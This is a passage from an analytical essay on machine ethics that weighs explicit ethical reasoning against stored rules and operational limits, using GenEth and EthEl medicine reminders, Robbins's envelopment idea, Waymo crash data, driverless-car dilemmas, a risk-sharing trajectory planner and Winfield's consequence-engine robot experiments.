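After GenEth had reproduced the earlier principle, Anderson and Anderson tried a new case in which the pill again offers only slight comfort, but the patient doesn't respond at all. The overseer needs to know, but the numbers were the same as for the man who had declined, so the principle would not have triggered an alert. GenEth flagged the contradiction, and the ethicist added a fourth duty, to maximise interaction. Alerting now scores 2 points higher than not alerting on that duty, which is enough to trigger the alert.

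Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested GenEth's principles with what they called an Ethical Turing Test, which checks how often a machine's choices match those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medicine reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the principles 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. A majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question.

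The figure should be discounted somewhat because about 60% of the questions came from the cases that had trained the system, and one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. They disagreed with it most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind, the dilemma that EthEl's principle came from. Still, 85% is respectable, and agreement was higher on the reminders. The test is good evidence that ethicists find the principles' answers acceptable, but no evidence that a robot has to work those answers out for itself, because a printed list of them would have scored as well.

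### A timer and a threshold

A designer could easily make such a list. On the 2013 scale, before the duty of interaction was added, harm is either at stake or not, and the benefit is nil, small or large, which gives six combinations. The principle favours alerting in four of them and leaving the man alone in the other two.

The passage of time doesn't change much. Suppose the man gradually loses a large benefit by missing the drug, at a steady rate over eight hours. The difference on doing good then rises from 0 to 4 and reaches 3 after six hours. A designer who knows this can set a timer for six hours, and both robots will alert the nurse at the same time. The doctor would still have to supply the figures for each drug, but the pharmacy's software could convert them into a list of alert times and print it on the label.

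Rosas would let an automated ambulance line run on stored rules. He thinks such rules are also enough for healthcare robots, except for a robot that had to make a patient feel cared for, in a sense close to love or friendship. That robot would need to adapt to such varied situations that it might have to reason about them.

The Andersons' caution strengthens the objection. They would keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists disagree, which leaves decisions whose answers the experts already know, and those are the easiest to store. EthEl's designers also ran the learning only once, before the robot reached a patient, and then wrote the resulting principle into its program.

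Formosa and Ryan compare EthEl with a "dumb bot" that can't consider anything morally relevant, and ask how the dumb bot could lead to a better outcome. They may be right about a robot that nags every patient into taking every pill. But a stronger alternative to EthEl is a robot whose designers have thought carefully about refusals and stored their conclusions in it. That robot can give the same reminders as EthEl, so the explicit principle adds no operational value to the decision about the pill. Any such value must come from handling situations the designers didn't list, giving reasons, or adjusting to the particular patient.

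### Situations nobody listed

One of the Andersons' main arguments is that principles can guide a robot in situations nobody listed. Like Scheutz, they doubt that designers can foresee every decision a robot might face. In their example, two care home residents want the television remote, and the robot gives it to one of them because the other watched her favourite programme the day before. A robot with a principle of fairness could also decide who gets to read a new book first, though nobody had programmed it for books. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, add that designers who rely on ad hoc prohibitions often restrict a robot more than they need to. A robot guided by principles could safely do more things in more places.

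The best evidence for this is that the learning program, given four of the 18 cases, got the other 14 right. The program did generalise, but only in a limited way, since all 18 cases were combinations of the same three duties. The patient who didn't respond was a more novel case, because the program had no way to represent something that mattered. The principle gave the wrong answer there, and the ethicist had to notice the error. The crude robot that emails the nurse after three unsuccessful reminders would have got him help if its designer had counted silence as a refusal.

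An explicit principle can probably handle familiar considerations in unfamiliar combinations, which could be very useful in a robot with a wider job. A later design by the Andersons has seven duties, including keeping commitments and preventing long periods of immobility, and chooses among six actions, such as charging its battery, reminding, warning and notifying. Listing every combination by hand would be tedious, and a designer might well make a mistake. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes versions of the approach in a simulated robot and a real one.

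Reasoning on the spot is also more useful when the robot has new information. After the doctor has entered the figures, EthEl learns only the time and whether the man has taken his pill, and a timer can handle both. If the robot could also tell that he had been sick in the night, or had just had bad news on the phone, the best action might depend on a combination of facts that nobody could have put on the label.

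Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* proposes robots with more of this ability, which would judge a situation by the character of the person acting, the nature of the deed and its likely consequences, then use formal logic to classify actions as obligatory, permissible or prohibited. In one example, a robot has to tell an intruder from a worried neighbour who heard someone fall. This is a harder problem than the pill, mostly because the robot has to recognise who is at the door. Once it knows that, a stored rule such as "let in neighbours who come to help" works well.

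### Reasons that people can check

An explicit principle also leaves a record of why the robot acted. When EthEl's successors choose an action, the program can identify which clause of the principle decided it and trace that clause to the cases it came from. A daughter who wants to know why the robot alerted the nurse could learn that her father's refusal risked harm, and could see the example the ethicists had agreed on.

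A timer can also provide a reason. Its designer only has to store a sentence with each threshold, such as "Dr Shah says that missing this tablet for four hours is dangerous". That would be enough explanation for most families, and possibly clearer than one produced by ethical reasoning.

A stronger argument for the explicit principle is that it is easy to correct. Anderson and Anderson point out that it keeps the ethics in one place, where people can audit and extend it. Suppose the care home finds that its robot calls nurses too readily over drugs that only provide comfort. With GenEth, an ethicist adds a case or two and the system revises the principle, checking it against all the older cases. With a separate timer for every drug, someone has to change dozens of entries and might miss some. An engineer could avoid this by keeping the threshold in one place, but would still lack the automatic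 check for contradictions. That check is useful during design, but the robot itself could run on a stored list that GenEth had helped to write.

### Adjusting to the person

EthEl adjusts its reminders to the drug but hardly at all to the person taking it, so two residents with the same prescription are reminded in the same way, even if one is grateful for reminders and the other finds them humiliating. Poulsen wants care robots to do better. He thinks good care depends on decisions a carer makes in the moment, in a relationship with a particular person, and he worries about a robot that can't work out that an elderly resident is lonely and needs company.

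He doesn't want every robot to make ethical decisions. He argues that a surgical robot should stick to its task, because changing its plan on ethical grounds could physically hurt the patient. Even a care robot, in his view, should make ethical decisions only in situations its designers have set in advance.

As evidence, Poulsen cites a 2019 study that he and Oliver Burmeister conducted with 102 participants. According to his summary, a care robot that aims to respect each user's values and adapts its actions to them is acceptable, usable and sensitive to those values. But he doesn't mention a comparison with a robot that behaves the same way for everyone, and users may find a robot acceptable without being better off with it. Poulsen also suggests that such a robot might reduce psychological harm and ultimately physical harm, but the study's reported results don't test this hypothesis.

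Poulsen also claims that only a robot that makes ethical decisions as it runs can be sensitive to values in this way, which seems too strong. On his first day, the old man could fill in a form asking for no more than two reminders, none during the football, and a call to the nurse before any call to his son. A fixed-rule robot could follow those instructions, and so act on his own values without having to infer them.

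Some residents fill in their preference forms carelessly, some change their minds, and some can no longer say what they want. A robot that noticed a resident always took his pill cheerfully after lunch might serve him better than one that followed his form. To find out, a care home could give some residents a robot with fixed reminders, some a robot that follows their forms, and some a robot that weighs their values in each situation. The home would count missed doses, unwanted reminders, needless calls to the nurse and calls that came too late. The comparison with the form-following robot is the important one, because a robot that treats everyone alike would be too easy to outperform.

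To guard against a robot that weighs values badly, Poulsen has the designer make the robot safe first and then add ethical decisions, with safety taking priority whenever the two conflict. This order makes sense for his self-driving wheelchair, though a joystick and an automatic brake would produce much the same behaviour without ethical reasoning.

The order works much less well for the pill. If missing a dose counts as a threat to the man's physical safety, a robot that always puts safety first can never accept his refusal of an important drug. This is the mistake Formosa and Ryan wanted ethical reasoning to prevent. Poulsen could avoid it by limiting "safety" to things like collisions and crushed fingers. His rule would then be harmless, but the robot would have no guidance on what to do about the pill at half past ten.

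## Can limits on where a robot works replace ethical reasoning?

Six stored answers can settle what the medicine robot should do about a refused pill, because so few facts bear on that decision. Many machine ethicists doubt that robots' decisions will stay so simple. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss this as the argument from complexity:

1. Robots' programs are becoming so complex that engineers cannot predict what a robot will do in a new situation.
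2. Homes, hospitals and streets keep producing new situations.
3. Engineers therefore cannot pick out every morally difficult situation in advance and write a rule for it.
4. So the robot needs moral competence to govern its own behaviour.

Unpredictability can come from a machine's program or from its surroundings. AlphaGo has an unpredictable program, but it plays on a fixed board with unchanging rules. A robot lawn mower has a simple program, but a hedgehog may be hidden in the grass. In the replies by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield doesn't accept complexity as a special reason for building moral machines, because all robots behave somewhat unpredictably in an unpredictable world. Whether a robot needs ethical reasoning depends on what can happen around it and what it can do in response.

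Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore propose restricting where robots work. They add that the argument depends on the assumption that people ought to put complex robots in places where unpredictable behaviour could cause problems. Neely doubts that such restrictions can work in the long run, because a truly autonomous machine would face a range of situations and need the flexibility to respond to them.

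### Dishwashers and envelopes

Robbins (2019) worked out the proposal in more detail in *AI and the path to envelopment*. "Envelopment", a term he took from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, means fitting a machine's surroundings, inputs and tasks to its abilities so that it encounters few unexpected situations.

Floridi's example is the dishwasher, which is a closed box and so avoids the problems a humanoid robot would have at a kitchen sink. The robot would constantly face new situations. Robbins imagines it scouring his new non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate. It would also share the kitchen with people, and "wash the dishes" might or might not include finding the dirty cups upstairs and sweeping up broken glass.

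A dishwasher also needs somebody to load it. The person who keeps the non-stick pan out uses the judgement that the humanoid robot would have needed. Limits on where a robot works often shift judgement to people in this way. This is usually a good trade-off, but it gets worse as the exceptions multiply.

Floridi uses envelopment to explain when robots succeed. Robbins goes further and makes it a condition for using them at all. He thinks people need to know five things about a machine before they can draw its envelope:

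- Its training data. Developers trained skin-cancer detectors mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and the detectors do poorly on darker skin.
- Its boundaries. A robot vacuum cleaner works on one floor of a home, which its owner can inspect for hazards. A robot guide for blind people could end up anywhere.
- Its inputs, including how it combines them. A mole classifier receives one photograph, while a driverless car combines the readings of many sensors.
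- Its function, meaning the job it is there to do. Without knowing this, nobody can test whether it does the job well.
- Its outputs. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs are every turn, swerve and application of the brakes.

Robbins doesn't think people need to know how the machine reaches its decisions. If a program classifies moles better than dermatologists do, he is content for it to remain a black box.

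The envelope doesn't have to be narrow in every respect. Robbins imagines feeding AlphaGo live pictures from security cameras all over the world, and notes that it would still produce only a legal move in Go. A machine with spinning blades and swinging hammers is acceptable inside the protected arena of a television robot fight. So a designer can either keep surprises out or make sure the machine's responses are harmless. The medicine robot with a locked tray has fairly harmless responses. A household robot run by a general AI model may do badly on both counts. Limits on where and when a weapon operates can help keep surprises out, but they can't make its responses harmless.

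### How many rules would it take?

Rosas accepts fixed rules wherever the domain is narrow enough to need only a "manageable set of moral rules". The number of possible situations grows very quickly as the domain widens. Suppose a designer lists yes-or-no facts that might affect what a care robot should do, such as whether the patient is awake, whether the patient has eaten and whether a nurse is on duty. Each new fact doubles the number of combinations, so ten facts give 1,024 situations and twenty give 1,048,576. At one minute per situation, the designer would need about two working days to cover ten facts and nearly nine years to cover twenty.

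Rosas makes an exception for a machine that can learn about anything and go anywhere. Such a machine would learn what could harm it, and he thinks it would be disastrous if the machine avoided those harms without regard for the effect on others.

A fixed rule need not mention all twenty facts, so fixed rules are more workable than the arithmetic makes them look. "If a person is in the way, stop" determines what the robot does in all 524,288 situations where a person is in the way. A second such rule, about another fact, covers half of the remaining situations. Ten such rules would leave only 1,024 situations to consider one by one. The robot could follow all ten without itself representing any moral content.

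These rules are crude, and among half a million situations there will be some in which stopping is the wrong thing to do. But ethical principles are also general rules and save labour in the same way, so the number of situations is a reason to use general rules but not to prefer ethical ones. To choose between them, a designer has to know how often the crude rules go wrong, how much harm results, and whether a robot with ethical reasoning would have done better in those cases. Driverless cars are a good source of evidence because they work among strangers, move fast and have produced a lot of data.

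### A taxi with a leaky envelope

Robbins thinks it would be very difficult to envelop a driverless car. Road signs and markings would have to transmit signals that the car could read in fog. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers would have to keep off the road, and the car would be unable to leave the prepared zone. He worries that people who couldn't afford a driverless car would have to put up with crumbling roads while the money went to new roads for driverless cars. He concludes that using a machine is unethical where its envelope is too difficult to build.

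Formosa and Ryan reply that confining self-driving cars to a fenced zone could make people less safe, because everyone outside it would be left with human drivers, who are more dangerous. They add that surprises would still occur inside the zone, such as one car breaking down in front of another or an animal getting through the fence.

Limits on where today's driverless taxis work leave much of their surroundings uncontrolled. Waymo runs its taxis only on urban roads that it has mapped, according to Quartz (2026). It also tightens these limits when it doubts its software. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars handle construction sites, as Tucson.com reported in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. But its taxis still share the streets with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers, so most of the surprises that worried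 Robbins can still happen.

Waymo calculates that its taxis have still been safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, with 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes avoided, which implies that the taxis had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025. Collisions with pedestrians were reduced by 93% and those with cyclists by 86%, according to Fakti.bg's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents*.

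These are the company's own calculations, but an outside study of a smaller sample found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't have to disclose how far their cars drive.

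This record weakens Robbins's case against cars without envelopes. His main objection was that nobody knows what inputs such a car will encounter, so nobody can know what harm it will do. He wrote that a hospital robot that decides which patients to see first might do less harm than people, but that showing this would be "next to impossible". Researchers have now come close to showing this for taxis in these cities by counting injuries, which didn't require a complete list of the situations a taxi could encounter. Robbins could fairly answer that somebody had to put the taxis on the road before anyone could count injuries.

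Waymo's safety record is weaker evidence about ethical reasoning, because it compares driverless taxis with human drivers, rather than taxis that use ethical reasoning with taxis that don't. Waymo says that it judges its cars' readiness by a "Safety Case", its set of methods for evaluating whether they are safe enough. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) quotes David Twohig, a former Waymo manager, who says that journalists and philosophers discuss whom a car should save, but engineers do not. Neither statement describes an ethical module, though Waymo's software may still give weight to, say, a cyclist's vulnerability. But anyone who thinks that ethical reasoning is critical to safe driving has to explain a large reduction in injuries that Waymo presents simply as the result of safety engineering.

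### "Slow down when unsure"

Much of good driving seems to follow from the general rule of slowing down when unsure. In January 2026 a child ran into the road in front of a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California. The taxi braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Waymo's own analysis found that a human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles an hour. A car at 6 miles an hour has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14. If Waymo is right, quick perception and hard braking greatly reduced the danger to the child, and weighing duties could not have added much in the time available.

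However, the rule is harder to program than it looks. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, considers a car approaching a pedestrian crossing that it can't see clearly. How much it should slow down depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely people are to be out in that neighbourhood at that hour. Human drivers judge this by feel, but an engineer has to choose numbers that every car with the same software will use at every such crossing. A small difference in caution that hardly matters for one driver causes a measurable number of injuries across a fleet.

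Engineers could have the car learn from human drivers instead of choosing the numbers themselves, but Himmelreich cites evidence that drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's age and race, and the car might copy this. The law can also create bad incentives. American courts base damages partly on a victim's lost income, so a manufacturer that wanted to even out its liability would have its cars drive more carefully in rich areas.

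A rule such as "slow down when unsure" involves a moral judgment, because somebody has to decide how much delay to passengers is acceptable for a given reduction in danger to pedestrians. But this is a policy decision, and engineers and regulators can spend months on it, consult the public and write the result into the software. It's hard to see what a car would gain by reconsidering it at each crossing, except where the right answer depends on information that only the car has.

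### Crashes that nobody can avoid

In their best-known example, Formosa and Ryan draw partly on the philosopher Patrick Lin to argue that driverless cars will sometimes have to decide alone whom to hit. Suppose a car can either swerve into a tree and kill its passenger or carry on and kill a child. A human driver would have no time to think and would act on instinct. A computer might have time to take moral considerations into account, and Formosa and Ryan believe a life-or-death decision is better when someone or something has done so.

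The example shows that how engineers prepare the car matters morally, but not that the car must do the moral thinking. Engineers can store an answer in the car, such as "Brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane." Rosas thinks that the law should determine what a car does in such dilemmas, and that the car should comply without any reasoning beyond working out the facts.

Himmelreich argues that even rare dilemmas will happen if enough cars drive for long enough. This is a reply to some writers' objection, which Himmelreich attributes to Noah Goodall, that the dilemmas are too rare to bother with. The blog Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* uses an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At that rate, a dilemma that arose once in 12 billion miles would still arise about 1,000 times a year.

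That's enough to require a policy, but the possible gain from a better one is small. The rate is only an illustration, but at that rate Waymo's fleet would have to drive about 44 times as far as it has so far to expect one dilemma. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the roads each year. Even if ethical reasoning saved a life in each of the 1,000 dilemmas, that would be less than 0.1% of those deaths, and a slight improvement in braking might well save more.

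Himmelreich has a better objection, which is that the dilemma may hardly be able to occur as philosophers describe it. It requires both that the car can't avoid a collision and that it has enough control to choose what it hits. He considers how this could come about:

- If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't avoid the crash, but it probably can't steer either.
- If the car is working and moving slowly, it can choose between a pedestrian and a wall. But the pedestrian might die while the passenger, with a car around her, might only be hurt, so the two harms are no longer equal.
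- If the car is moving fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it may have too little time to steer.

He offers this as a worry, not a proof, and some combination of speed and road could probably satisfy both conditions. A car would also have to recognise such a situation from probabilities alone. It might estimate a 70% chance that it can't stop in time and a 60% chance that the shape beside the road is a person, and a principle for choosing between certain deaths gives little guidance in that case.

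Twohig goes further and says that a car should never face a dilemma, because its designers built it never to react too late. The Santa Monica crash suggests that "never" is too strong, but that crash was not a dilemma, since braking was the obvious thing to do.

Himmelreich also thinks that the dilemmas invite the wrong kind of answer. People disagree deeply about whom a car should protect, and he calls finding rules they can all live with a political problem. If he is right, that is a reason to publish a rule in advance instead of leaving the choice to a car's split-second judgement, so that citizens can debate the rule before anyone dies.

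### Sharing out risk

*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Basl and Behrends) observes that discussion of the subject has mostly been about accident scenarios. Cars also distribute danger on ordinary journeys, for example when they choose how much room to leave a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that uses explicit ethical principles to make this choice.

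1. The planner generates many possible paths for the next short stretch of driving. For each path it estimates the risk to every road user, by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on things like speed, mass and the angle of impact, with a separate calculation for people who have no vehicle around them. The planner ignores age and sex.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether the risk stays below a fixed maximum. It uses a path from a lower level only if the higher ones are empty. This can keep the car behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous.
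3. It gives each remaining path a cost that combines risk, travel time and comfort. If no fully valid path exists, only risk counts.
4. The car follows the cheapest path for one time step, and then the planner starts again.

The cost of risk is:

J = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁R

B is the average risk across all road users. E is the average gap in risk between one road user and another, so a high E means some people bear far more danger than others. M reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. R reduces the weight given to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule, but always leaves some of that risk in the sum. The w's are weights, which people have to choose.

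The terms can favour different choices, as in this invented example. A taxi can either pass close to a cyclist or swing wide towards an oncoming van. The table gives the risks in arbitrary units, and the total includes only B and E, weighted equally.

| Path | Taxi | Cyclist | Van | Average (B) | Average gap (E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

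A planner that protected only its own passengers would pass close to the cyclist, as would one that minimised the average risk. The planner with the fairness term passes wide, accepting slightly more danger overall so that the cyclist doesn't bear most of it. This makes the taxi worse at minimising harm, but better at its job if that job includes not shifting danger onto people outside the car.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with a "selfish" planner, which considered only the risk to the car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, pedestrians and cyclists faced much less danger under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. They describe this as moving risk onto the car, which reduces the risk to vulnerable people more than it increases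 the car's.

The result is encouraging, but the planner was designed to minimise the measure it did well on. The harm from crashes that happened in the simulation is more telling, and for other road users it was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They also left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

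*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) supports the idea behind the planner. It presents software that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view, and finds that the risk to others generally differs from the risk to the car. An engineer who considers only the risk to the car can therefore miss danger the car creates for other people.

These planners are a harder case for fixed rules than the medicine robot is, because nobody can list every arrangement of cyclists, vans and wet corners the way a pharmacy can list alert times for a drug. The car therefore has to weigh each situation itself. The planner also counts as an explicit ethical agent by Formosa and Ryan's standard, because it represents harm and fairness and computes with them. But its designers haven't shown that the fairness term works better than simpler restrictions. They didn't compare it with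 a planner that minimises everyone's average risk and always leaves a cyclist a metre and a half of room. In the invented example, that passing distance might rule out the close path without any calculation of fairness.

### When stopping does harm

A robot can stop when it can't determine what to do. This works well for a lift or a dishwasher, but Fossa objects that a machine that stops at every moral question loses its appeal.

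The strength of his objection depends on how often the machine freezes. A taxi that moved only when there was no danger would never leave the kerb, because every path through traffic carries some risk of collision. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Geisslinger and colleagues avoid it by setting a maximum acceptable risk above zero. But a taxi that gets stuck on one journey in a thousand is still useful. The more serious problem is that stopping can hurt people, and some of the documented cases are bad enough to examine individually.

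In 2026 a Waymo taxi standing across a road in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Jalopnik's *Waymo Blocks Ambulance From Reaching Mass Shooting* describes the taxi as making no effort to line up with the traffic or let the ambulance through. The article also suggests that the delay may have led to deaths, but offers no evidence that it did. The taxi may have failed to recognise the ambulance, which would be a fault of perception, or failed to find a way out of its position, which would be a fault of planning. A lack of ethical reasoning is an unlikely cause, because "clear the road for emergency vehicles" is a well-known rule that is easy to store.

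In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after some kinds of crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. This was mainly a failure of perception. A car capable of ethical reasoning would have done the same if it hadn't detected the woman underneath it. A simpler rule, such as staying put after hitting a person until a human has checked, would help only if the car could detect that it had hit a person. Staying put after every serious collision would have been safer for her, but on a fast road it could cause a second crash.

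Stopping caused a different problem in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis stalled at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. The fault was in planning, specifically in a safeguard that relied on staff being free to answer. The cars' perception was mostly adequate, since they detected that the lights were out.

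Ethical reasoning could help most in this case. Each taxi had a sensible reason to wait, but together they held up everyone else, and a car that took into account the delay to the people behind it might have moved sooner. It would have needed data showing that hundreds of other taxis were waiting too, which the company had but the single car may not have had. A simpler remedy is a time limit, after which a taxi that has received no answer drives slowly through the junction on its own. Someone at the company would have to choose the limit, and thirty seconds might be right on an ordinary evening but far too long with a fire engine behind.

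## What happened when robots were built to act ethically?

Waymo's safety record doesn't show what ethical reasoning would add to a robot. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), a group in Bristol, studied that question more directly in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They gave one small tabletop robot a simple ethical rule and observed whether it would protect another.

Winfield had thought an ethical robot was impossible. In his talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025), he explains that he changed his mind by considering someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander who intervenes has to be kind, but she also has to predict what will happen if she does nothing. Roboticists already had software that could make such predictions, because they routinely test a robot's program in a simulator before trying it on the real machine. Winfield's idea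 was to keep the simulator running while the robot moved.

### The consequence engine

The team called this simulator a consequence engine. It works like this:

1. The engine takes the current position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. It simulates each action the robot could take next, along with what the other person would do in the meantime.
3. It scores the danger in each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), once for the robot and once for the human.
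4. A rule then chooses. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the human least unsafe.
5. Half a second later, the engine starts again.

Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
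|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

Under the ethical rule, the robot turns right and bumps into the human, because a slow collision is better for her than a fall. If it considered only its own safety, it would turn left or stand still.

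Once a human is in danger, the rule ignores the robot's own score. This doesn't change the choice in the table, but if a fifth action wrecked the robot and lowered the human's danger from 4 to 3, the rule would select it. Someone has to decide whether sparing a person a slight bruise is worth losing a robot, and here the designers decided when they wrote the rule.

For the real trials the team used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. They called the ethical one A, after Asimov, and the one standing in for a human H. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Only A had its location. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second it could simulate the next ten seconds for about 30 actions. It needed a laptop, and a tracking system supplied the robots' positions. The team had programmed the map of the arena in advance, so A could not have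 responded to changes in its surroundings.

### One to rescue, then two

On its own, A always reached its goal without entering the hole. When the team added H and pointed it at the hole, A left its route, moved into H's path and then continued to its goal. A saved H in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

H missed the hole partly because of its own programming. It had sensors for avoiding obstacles, so it turned aside when A came close. A pedestrian looking at her phone might step around the robot and fall in anyway.

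The trial shows that the rule made A more useful than an identical robot with no concern for H, which would have driven past. It doesn't show an advantage over restraint by design. Anyone who knows where a hole is can put a barrier round it, and a robot with the fixed rule "if someone is heading for the hole, get in front of them" would probably have done as well as A, since H drove in a straight line and the designers had told A where the hole was. The best argument for the engine is that a robot with a simulator can work out hazards as it meets them, so its designers don't have to list them all. That would be an advantage over a fixed rule, but a trial with one hazard on a fixed map could not test it.

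Winfield writes in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) that the team felt the paper needed more than a success, so they added a second stand-in, H2, and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole. A saved both in 3 of 33 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14 (42%), though Winfield says there was clearly time to save one.

The videos showed that A failed because it would start towards one robot, detect the other and turn towards that one instead. The engine chose again every half-second, so A could keep changing direction until it was too late to reach either robot. Winfield calls this dithering. When A did save a robot, it was often by luck. No two runs began exactly the same way, and sometimes the engine predicted danger for one robot slightly before the other, which gave A a head start.

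### Was it an ethical failure?

Georgia Tech's news item *Ethical trap* (2015) presented the robot as paralysed by the choice of whom to save. Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky, who said that a more capable robot would have solved the problem but more ethics would not, objected to this kind of publicity. They thought it misleading to suggest that the robot made ethical decisions at all. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), likewise traces the hesitation to the program, which gave A no way to rank the two robots.

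They are right about the dithering. A had no memory of which robot it had been trying to save, so a designer could have fixed most of the problem by making A stay with its first target until that robot was safe. In the runs where it had time for one rescue, A would then have saved one robot, and it could still have tried to save the second.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, call this remedy "just as bad" because it cures indecision by stopping the robot from changing its choice. That seems too harsh for their experiment. It would be fair in a busier place, where the first person might notice the hole and stop while the second broke into a run. But a designer could handle that case by letting the robot switch targets only when the second person's need is clearly more urgent. Such a margin wouldn't count as ethical reasoning, since thermostats use a similar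 one to stop a boiler from turning on and off every few seconds.

A faster robot would also have helped, but even a fast robot could face more people in danger than it can reach, and then something has to determine whom it saves. Winfield's team deliberately gave their robot no rule for this, because they thought ethicists should write it and because they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

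If the people in danger are in the same position, picking one at random is defensible, and sticking with whichever the robot detects first is close to random. If they aren't, the designers need a priority, such as going first to the person who will reach the hole soonest. So Miller's group can explain the 14 failures, but even with better engineering the moral question will still come up, though less often. Designers could still store the answer beforehand, like the doctors' priority list for an automated ambulance line.

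Some also doubt that A reasoned ethically at all. Sharkey suggests that it may be closer to a cash machine, and so an implicit agent, because it handles only one kind of situation and can't justify what it does. Winfield reported on Robohub that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper thought people could legitimately call it ethical in a limited sense, since it judges actions by their consequences. Her view fits Formosa and Ryan's standard better, because A represents harm to others and computes with it, even though its ethics consist of a column of numbers and an if-statement.

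### A separate ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the experiment to a pair of Nao humanoids, the model the Andersons had used. They put the ethics in a separate layer, which checks what the robot's ordinary controller is about to do and can overrule it. Arkin had earlier designed his ethical governor for weapons as a separate module too. A separate layer is easier to inspect, and engineers can fit it to different robots without redesigning each one.

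The layer generates some alternative actions, predicts how each would turn out and scores the results. The score depends on how far someone ends up from the danger:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance in metres. A person who reaches the danger scores 0.08, one who stops 30 centimetres short scores 0.62, and one who stops a metre away scores almost 1. The layer treats a person as in danger unless the score is above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 centimetres. If the person is in danger or has given the robot an order, the layer uses only the person's score. Otherwise it adds the robot's score to the person's. The layer takes control when its best and worst options differ by more than 0.2.

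With one stand-in for a human, the robot behaved as Vanderelst and Winfield intended. It kept itself out of danger when nothing else was at stake, and moved towards danger to stop the stand-in from getting there. But they had slowed the stand-in to about 3 centimetres a second, while the robot could move at 8, so Miller's group could fairly argue that the result was partly due to the robot's greater speed.

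Vanderelst and Winfield then sent two humans towards separate dangers, with one human moving faster than the other. A sensible rescuer would try to stop the faster one first and then go back for the slower one. The robot went for the slower one, who was further from harm. Vanderelst and Winfield had not expected this, and they accept that people could regard it as unethical.

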